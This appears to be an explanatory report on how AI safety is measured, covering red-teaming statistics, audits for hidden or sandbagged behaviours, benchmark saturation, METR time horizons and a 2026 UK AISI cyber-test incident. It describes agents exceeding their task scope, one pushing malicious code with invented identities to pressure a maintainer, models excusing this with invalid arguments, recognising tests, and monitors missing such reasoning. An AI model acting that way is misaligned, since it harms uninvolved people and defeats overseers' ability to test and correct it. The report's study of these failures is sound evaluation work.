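The comparison with 4,400 prompts somewhat favors red-teaming, because it assumes a campaign that easily tells two models apart, while the benchmark has to separate two models whose rates of harmful answers differ only twofold. A campaign of about 2,300 independent prompts would get a harmful answer from the 0.1% model 90% of the time, but also from the 0.05% model 68% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time with the dangerous model and only 10% with the safe one, the testers would have to find something that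 the dangerous model can do and the safe one mostly can't. This is plausible for an ability such as planning a complicated cyberattack, but less so for two models that differ only in how often their refusals fail.

### Testing the testers

A developer can measure how often testers miss a dangerous ability by giving them a positive control, a model known to have that ability. The school could give the teacher a chatbot that the secretary has already caught forging notes, without telling the teacher about the forgeries. If she finds nothing in half of her sessions, then finding nothing in one afternoon with a new chatbot is weak evidence that it can't forge notes. She would also need sessions with a harmless chatbot to measure how often she raises false alarms. Kaur reports that AI companies routinely build models suitable as positive controls, but almost never publish how often their testers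 find the dangerous ability in them.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often an automated investigator finds a hidden behaviour. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 such behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

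At those rates, a clean result would lower the chance of a hidden behaviour from 50% to 39% or 30% if the agent never raised a false alarm. These are best cases, because the experiment didn't measure false alarms. The agent had to submit ten guesses at the end of every run, so it never declared a model clean.

Averages also hide large differences in success rates between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it succeeded in only 1 of 16 on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. If every run independently had the average 35.5% chance of success, the probability of 16 misses in a row would be about 1 in 1,100. With a 1-in-16 chance per run, it would be 36%. Repeating the same investigation therefore adds less evidence than the average suggests, because the repeats tend to miss the same behaviours. A different tool raised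 the agent's success on the sceptical model to 15 of 16 runs, so after a few clean runs it may be better to change the method than to repeat it.

Some methods may not distinguish models that have a hidden behaviour from models that don't. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried ten prompting attacks on five pairs of models. Only one model in each pair had a planted behaviour, but the attacks produced that behaviour at indistinguishable rates in both. A clean result from such an attack would be no evidence of whether a model has the behaviour.

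Kane and colleagues could tell the models in each pair apart by training a small share of each model's parameters on examples of the behaviour, because models that already had the behaviour learned it faster. They haven't yet compared this method with others in a realistic audit. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), testers couldn't reliably distinguish harmless models from those hiding an ability, but the experiment had too few models to estimate error rates.

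A positive control is only useful if it resembles the models the developer is worried about. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model with a planted behaviour should show it reliably and otherwise stay as capable as the original. Earlier projects usually measured how reliably the behaviour appeared, but seldom whether the model had stayed as capable. A damaged model might be unusually easy to catch, which would make the testers look better than they are. Testers may also do better on a control than on a real model that recognises the test and hides its ability.

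### Eight test suites

Kaur checked whether eight widely used test suites have enough prompts to catch a model that rarely gives harmful responses. If a model's harm rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 independent prompts to keep the chance of the model passing by luck below 5%, and seven of the eight have at least that many. If the harm rate is 0.1%, a suite needs 2,995, but the largest has only 2,100. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass AdvBench 59% of the time.

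Comparing two models takes more prompts than checking one. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the existing suites, they would have a 15% to 59% chance. A developer could therefore have good evidence that its new model's harm rate is below 1% but be unable to show that the model is safer than the last one.

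These results depend only on the number of prompts in each suite and on harm rates that Kaur assumed from sparse published estimates, so they don't show which suite has the best questions. She also treats the prompts as independent, although accounting for the design effect would make most suites look weaker.

The suites don't all measure the same thing, either. AdvBench and HarmBench mainly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they are safeguard tests. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. Kaur acknowledges that putting them on one scale is a simplification, but argues that it is justified because people cite all eight to support release decisions.

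She also found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench differ markedly from 9,089 real user queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and people trying to cause mass harm may ask different questions. A developer can't use a clean result on either suite to put an upper limit on the harm rate among real attackers without showing that the test prompts resemble those attackers' prompts.

### Refusals and abilities

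A harm rate describes refusals better than abilities. A model may refuse the same request 999 times and comply on the thousandth, so it is useful to measure how often its safeguards fail. But if it lacks the knowledge for some step, it may fail every time, and further attempts add little. A low success rate can still matter when the user can check each answer. Someone attacking a computer system can try one piece of code after another, but a novice in a laboratory may not be able to tell which of a hundred sets of instructions would work.

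Capability tests therefore usually give graded scores instead of counting harmful answers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that a programming model from Meta scored 32.7% on a test of practical biology knowledge, compared with 33.0% for human experts and 47.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The rule of three doesn't apply here because none of these scores is zero. More questions would reduce the margin of error, which is about 6 percentage points, but wouldn't show whether a model at expert level is dangerous.

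Likelihood ratios still apply if testers treat a score below the cut-off as the clean result. They would need to know how often models with and without the dangerous ability score that low. If 30% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones do, a low score divides the odds that a model is dangerous by three. To estimate the 30%, testers need positive controls, meaning models that have already shown the ability in more realistic tests. A comparison with human experts can't supply that figure, because a person's score doesn't show how often a dangerous model would score lower.

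## What happens when models outgrow the tests?

In that example, 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones score below the cut-off. A score above it multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by seven, because 70% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones score that high. If models improved until 99% of dangerous ones and 90% of safe ones scored above the cut-off, a high score would multiply the odds by only 1.1. A low score would be more reassuring than before, but hardly any model would get one.

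A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the top that its scores no longer distinguish them. This mainly hurts developers who want to show that a model is safe. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says that developers implicitly relied on low scores. If a model can't pass a biology quiz, it probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon. Once a model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument, but passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the quiz never covered the money, materials or laboratory technique that an attacker would also need.

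Some tests used in biology lost their value within months. LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

### How benchmarks wear out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared 60 text-based benchmarks on 14 properties that might affect saturation. They measured saturation by the gap between the best and fifth-best models:

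R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the statistical noise. The researchers counted a benchmark as highly saturated if its index was 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 reached that level.

Akhtar and colleagues' ranking of the benchmarks is more reliable than their headline figure of nearly half, because the exact count depends on how they estimated the noise. They use the square root of the number of questions, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 86%. Their method treats the 400 questions as 20, which gives a standard error of about 10 points and an index of 0.86. Counting all 400 gives a standard error of 2.3 points and an index of 0.05. When the researchers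 tried the second method on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. But size is also a real advantage, since a larger test can detect smaller differences between models.

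Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so age may explain some of their disadvantage. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either. A developer that rewrites its biology quiz as short essays shouldn't expect the quiz to stay useful for longer because of that change alone.

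Leading models' scores can also cluster well below 100%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The cause may be a limit on what current models can do or a fault in the test. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had checks that rejected working solutions. In a test for dangerous capabilities, such a fault would make models look safer than they are.

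### Hacking puzzles and real targets

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 easily beat older cybersecurity benchmarks, which consist of narrow puzzles such as scripted hacking challenges. David Slater, a co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, said that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He called benchmarks "useless", though he has an interest in saying so because he sells an alternative. But OpenAI didn't rely on test scores alone to judge Astra either.

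Solving every puzzle doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. A puzzle has a known solution, and usually nobody is trying to stop the attacker. The clearest evidence of what models could do to real targets came from accidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing.

Something similar happened in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. A score based on how often it retrieved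 the data would not have shown this.

The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. This makes the tests safer but less like the conditions in which an attacker would use the model.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures ability on a scale with no upper limit. It estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human needs, before a model fails half the time. METR calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. The share of tasks a model completes, by contrast, cannot exceed 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks related to research and software engineering.

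As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour one. If b is 0.5, its chance already falls to 80% on a 45-minute task.

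A 12-hour horizon means that a model is predicted to succeed about half the time on METR tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate may not hold for other 12-hour jobs, because METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are for people new to the project, who are slower than someone who already knows the code.

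Although the scale has no upper limit, METR's tasks only go up to a certain length. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for the model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

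A month later, the new set was nearly too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table compares this with METR's estimates for earlier models.

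| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

Suppose a company had set a cut-off of 40 hours for stricter safeguards. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 is far below that, but the interval extends well above it. The company would have to add the safeguards as a precaution or find other evidence.

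The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Excluding the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

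In that reanalysis, the time it takes for the horizon to double changed by less than 10% under every variation. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend can therefore be useful for forecasting even when nobody knows the exact horizon of any model. But a company with a cut-off score needs to know the horizon itself. The trend does depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

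Equal increases in the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

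### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but testing them on people is expensive. Cotra also doubts that time horizons still work as a measure for projects lasting months. An hour of debugging is a single task because the programmer has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a year-long project usually divides into smaller pieces. If AI agents could do each piece and keep good enough records, they might complete the whole project without being able to do any single year-long task. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring how long a large team would take, rather than one person, since a team can share out the pieces.

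On 20 November 2026, METR published new results under a title that describes AI research abilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

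The update also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. How much this shows depends on how strict the researchers' standard for "useful" was. If their verdict is right, models can't yet solve saturation by designing harder tests themselves.

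Judgement tasks may take longer to saturate, partly because developers can't easily train a model on work that software can't mark. But the scores depend on who marks the work, so METR has given up some of the repeatability that makes a benchmark useful.

A forecast of how long a test will last can be badly wrong. One group measures time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. Because Astra nearly saturated the tasks, the group was confident only that the figure was between 8 minutes and an hour.

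### Asking the staff

When scores no longer distinguish between models, a developer can ask the people who use the models. Anthropic surveyed its staff for its February 2026 risk report to help show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development.

METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because too few people had answered, the response options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Staff who use a model every day may notice abilities that no benchmark covers, but may also misjudge how much the model helps them.

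METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. What it had learned since the model's release led it to agree that the risk was very low. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

By autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares this figure with a rough calculation. METR had found that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. From there, Cotra estimates how much faster the researchers must be working:

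1. Abilities depend on computing power as well as better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, these have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times.
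3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the faster pace after several months might therefore take about 10 times as much labour.

Cotra considers the result very uncertain. Its closeness to the staff's figure is mildly reassuring, but different assumptions in the second step would change the result considerably. For example, if labour mattered twice as much as computing power, the range would fall from 4–9 to about 3–5.

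### Watching the work

Developers can also look at what a model achieves in real work. Anthropic now defines one of its capability thresholds for AI research partly in these terms, and the definition includes no benchmark score. According to Cotra, a model reaches the threshold when overall progress is, or is likely to become, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

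Although the rule sets a numerical threshold, people disagree about whether Anthropic has reached it. The company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's investigation, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

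Outsiders can't settle the matter because most of the best evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could support more than one interpretation. Unlike a public benchmark, which anyone can try to rerun, a study of how a company's staff work requires access to the company.

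Data from real work can also make models look weaker than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on internal use with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure these horizons directly, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

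Benchmarks may overstate some dangerous capabilities more than others. An attacker who tries to break into a computer can usually see whether the attempt worked, much as software can check the answer to one of METR's tasks. A cyberattack may therefore resemble the benchmark more closely than ordinary office work does.

Evidence from real use also comes late, because the model already has a dangerous ability by the time the company sees it at work. For this reason, METR asked Anthropic to report evidence that would give earlier warning. Controlled trials that measure uplift can provide some of this evidence before release, but they are slow and expensive.

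### Arguments from inability

In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He expected that developers would soon be unable to call a model safe just because it couldn't do anything dangerous, and would then have to show that their safeguards worked. One way to do this is a control evaluation, in which people and AI models look for ways an uncooperative model might defeat its safeguards, then test whether the model can carry them out. Chan said at the time that the industry was "not at all" ready for this.

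The forecast was about right for biology, since Anthropic and several other developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025. It came true somewhat later for cyberattacks, with OpenAI's verdict on Astra in September 2026.

For misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, arguments from inability lasted longer than forecast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, began its case with the claim that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In October, METR assessed the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.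 METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Harder benchmarks would do little to strengthen this argument, because a model that could act covertly might also hide the ability during a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its case is limited because its models may be better at acting covertly, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

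## How much do open-ended findings depend on the testers?

METR's doubt about Anthropic's methods would be even harder to settle for open-ended red-teaming, because much of the method is the testers' own knowledge and judgment. Two laboratories that run the same benchmark with the same settings should get about the same score, but two red teams probing the same model may find different failures. Someone who reads only one team's report can't tell what the other team would have added.

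### Teams, briefs and time

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. In its summary, CSET notes that a company organising a red-teaming exercise predicts what harm its model might do, and that these predictions influence who joins the team, which scenarios the team tries, and what the company does with the results. A company worried about weapons might recruit chemists and biologists, who could easily overlook any capability the model has for fraud. CSET therefore regards a red-teaming result as a snapshot of what can happen under particular conditions. This is expert opinion, and CSET gives no measurements.

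The available measurements mostly compare tools and methods. AuditBench showed how much the choice of tool can matter. In another experiment, human testers working over several turns did far better than single-turn automated attacks. Neither experiment gave several human teams the same model, brief and time.

A developer could measure the difference between teams with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the French teacher and a maths teacher each spend an afternoon with the school's chatbot without comparing notes. She finds 12 kinds of trouble and he finds 10, of which 4 are on both lists. Since she found 4 of his 10, she has probably found about 40% of all the kinds there are:

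12 ÷ 0.4 = 30

Together they have found 18, so about 12 remain. The estimate will be too low if the teachers tend to miss the same things, which is likely if they work at the same school. But a small overlap would still be a reason not to rely on either list alone.

Testers also need enough time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before it used the model more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while Anthropic was monitoring the model in use. Long tasks on a network had been hard to test in a day.

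Testers who stop at the first refusal can miss a failure. In one of *GreyZone*'s cases, an AI agent rejected a request from an automated red-teaming service. The service then claimed to have authorisation, the agent accepted the claim, and confidential information eventually leaked. In another case, the service used the application's replies to improve its request but never obtained the target secret, so a tester who counted helpful-sounding replies as successes would have reported a leak that didn't happen.

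### When success rates can be compared

Red teams often report an attack success rate, and readers use it to judge which of two models is safer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such a comparison is meaningful if the two rates estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately. Red-teaming studies make mistakes similar to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

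Huang and colleagues, for example, reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to the model Llama 2 13B, against 31% for a rival attack. For the rival, they collected one response to each request. For their own, they collected 392 and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. Even if an attack has only a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 is:

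1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98

The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore poor evidence that the first attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone by sending 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, unaltered, 50 times each, with the model set to vary its answers widely. They got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent power may come from the number of tries.

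Two models can have the same success rate on one try and very different rates on many. Suppose one model always gives harmful answers to the same 20 of 100 requests and never to the other 80, while another answers each of the 100 harmfully one time in five. Both score 20% on a single try, but if testers count the best of 49 tries, the first still scores 20% and the second scores almost 100%. Testers should choose the figure that fits their threat model, since only an attacker who can recognise a good answer benefits from generating many.

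The judge can also make equally safe models look different. If a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average:

reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

The table works through an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, in which the judge is equally accurate overall on both systems.

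| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes caught | 76% | 90% |
| Failures wrongly counted | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Something like this happened when Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Claude 2.1. Their judges often mistook one of its safe ways of responding for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately on each model, and checking the requests as well. Of ten requests in Chu and colleagues' category of forbidden political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if the model had complied.

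Kaur takes the paper to mean that red-teaming studies rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises meant only to show that a failure is possible from this criticism. A reproducible failure is valid evidence no matter who found it. Differences between testers matter much more when a company reports finding no failures or says that its new model is safer than the last.

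Some measures depend on the testers more directly. The UK government has reported how long red-teamers at its AI Security Institute (AISI) took to find a general way past a model's safeguards. A team gets better with practice, so if it needs longer for a newer model, the safeguards have probably improved. A shorter time is harder to interpret, because the safeguards may be weaker or the team may have learned from earlier attempts.

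### Elicitation under both methods

Benchmark scores also depend on the testers' effort. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the leading models appear to be improving. In work with the testing company Irregular, it also found that larger computing budgets raise success rates on cyber tasks. Newer models may make better use of a larger budget, so a developer that keeps the same limit for every new model may underestimate how much its models have improved.

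Benchmark testers can write down most of their effort, so another laboratory can copy the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget. A red team can report its hours and tools, but other testers can't copy the hunches that guided its work.

As a partial remedy in tests of safeguards, CSET suggests having the team attack the model both with and without its protections. If the testers get nothing dangerous from the unprotected version either, their failure against the protected one is little evidence that the safeguards work, because the model may lack the ability or the team may not know how to draw it out.

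### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, AISI ran its cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, under permissive conditions meant to show what a capable attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that went beyond the task and targeted real people and organisations. They occurred in ten runs, nine with Claude Mythos 5 and one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. People who had never agreed to take part in the test still had to deal with an agent that was trying to deceive them.

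Nobody at AISI was looking for this behaviour. The actions began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff then read the agent's record, found the malicious code, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The incident supports testing under realistic conditions more than it supports open-ended red-teaming. The agents had a fixed task in an open environment, where they could reach the real internet and try whatever they liked. Without internet access, they could not have approached a stranger, and the test would have missed that behaviour.

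The finding also depended on how many times AISI ran the challenge. If each Mythos 5 run had an independent 9-in-43 chance of going wrong, a team that ran the challenge five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which went wrong in one run out of 35, the chance would have been about 87%.

The runs weren't fully independent, however. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so some of the later runs might not have gone wrong otherwise. A faulty prompt may also have contributed, because in some runs it led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

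AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. It is also adding checks that agents can solve the task in the intended way.

Other testers had similar problems. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about an incident in its own tests of OpenAI's models. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly halted its own, then resumed both with more controls.

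Live monitoring may preserve some of the realism that a closed network would remove. If a monitor blocks an agent's first message to a stranger, the testers still learn that the agent tried to send one, but not what it would have done if the message had gone through.

### The same model, asked and observed

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the progress summary the model was working from, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue in a simulation, where another program generated the responses to its actions and nothing reached the internet.

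After about four additions, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the attack, it usually said, correctly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when they let it continue working, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. At the observed rate of 12%, a tester who stopped after ten samples would have had a 28% chance of seeing no attack.

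A red team that only interviewed Mythos 5 could have concluded that it understood the limits of its task and would respect them. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they told the researchers an attack would cause real harm. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

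AISI also turned the incident into a fixed test of 100 simulated cyber challenges in which a model might attack people unconnected with its task. Järviniemi and colleagues gave the test to eight models and found that other models made the same kind of attack as Mythos 5. They made this comparison within about three months of the accidental finding in the original test.

### Models that recognise a test

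Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

A model that recognises a test may be more careful than usual if it infers that someone is checking its conduct, or may do things it would otherwise avoid if it infers that no real people are involved.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, but that the developers there were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 seems to have used the second conclusion as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained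 a file meant for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors should sometimes have supported the opposite view.

The opposite problem arose with Claude Opus 5.5, a later model that did not attack in the re-run of the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the re-run because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

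Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating bad behaviour as important evidence, even if the model says it is in a simulation. Some models also say this during real use, so a model that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a simulation could still do so in the real world.

These experiments don't compare fixed tests with open-ended ones, and either kind could be easier for a model to recognise as a test. A model may have seen a benchmark's questions, or similar ones, in training. But in a long simulated task, the program that generates the responses has to keep them consistent, and one implausible reply can reveal that the task is a test. AISI based its simulation on the record of a real incident, and Astra still recognised it as a test.

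Some clues come from the test environment rather than the tasks. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite measures to prevent this. Such clues would expose both benchmarks and red-teaming sessions as tests, so hiding them may matter more than choosing between the two methods.

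### What automated auditors add

Automation makes exploration much easier to repeat. Järviniemi and colleagues could return seven models to the same moment, change one piece of information, and observe the result. Human testers, by contrast, remember what they learned in the previous attempt. A second laboratory could also repeat the whole automated investigation if it had the records and access to the models.

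The gain in coverage is less certain, since the four automated services in GreyZone together covered only 18 of 46 scenarios. But automation lets testers examine far more material. After learning of four incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during tests, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to get through them. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

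Finding the four incidents again is a useful but narrow positive control, because all four came from tests built by the same partner and the first scan checked only for signs of internet access. The review is good evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked many similar incidents, but it could have missed a serious failure of another kind.

Automated reviewers can also accept a model's faulty justifications. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's earlier analysis of one of its own incidents, which found that the company's transcript monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified its actions. A monitor that relies on explicit reasoning about harm would also miss many cases. Such reasoning appeared in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in AISI's simulation, depending on the model.

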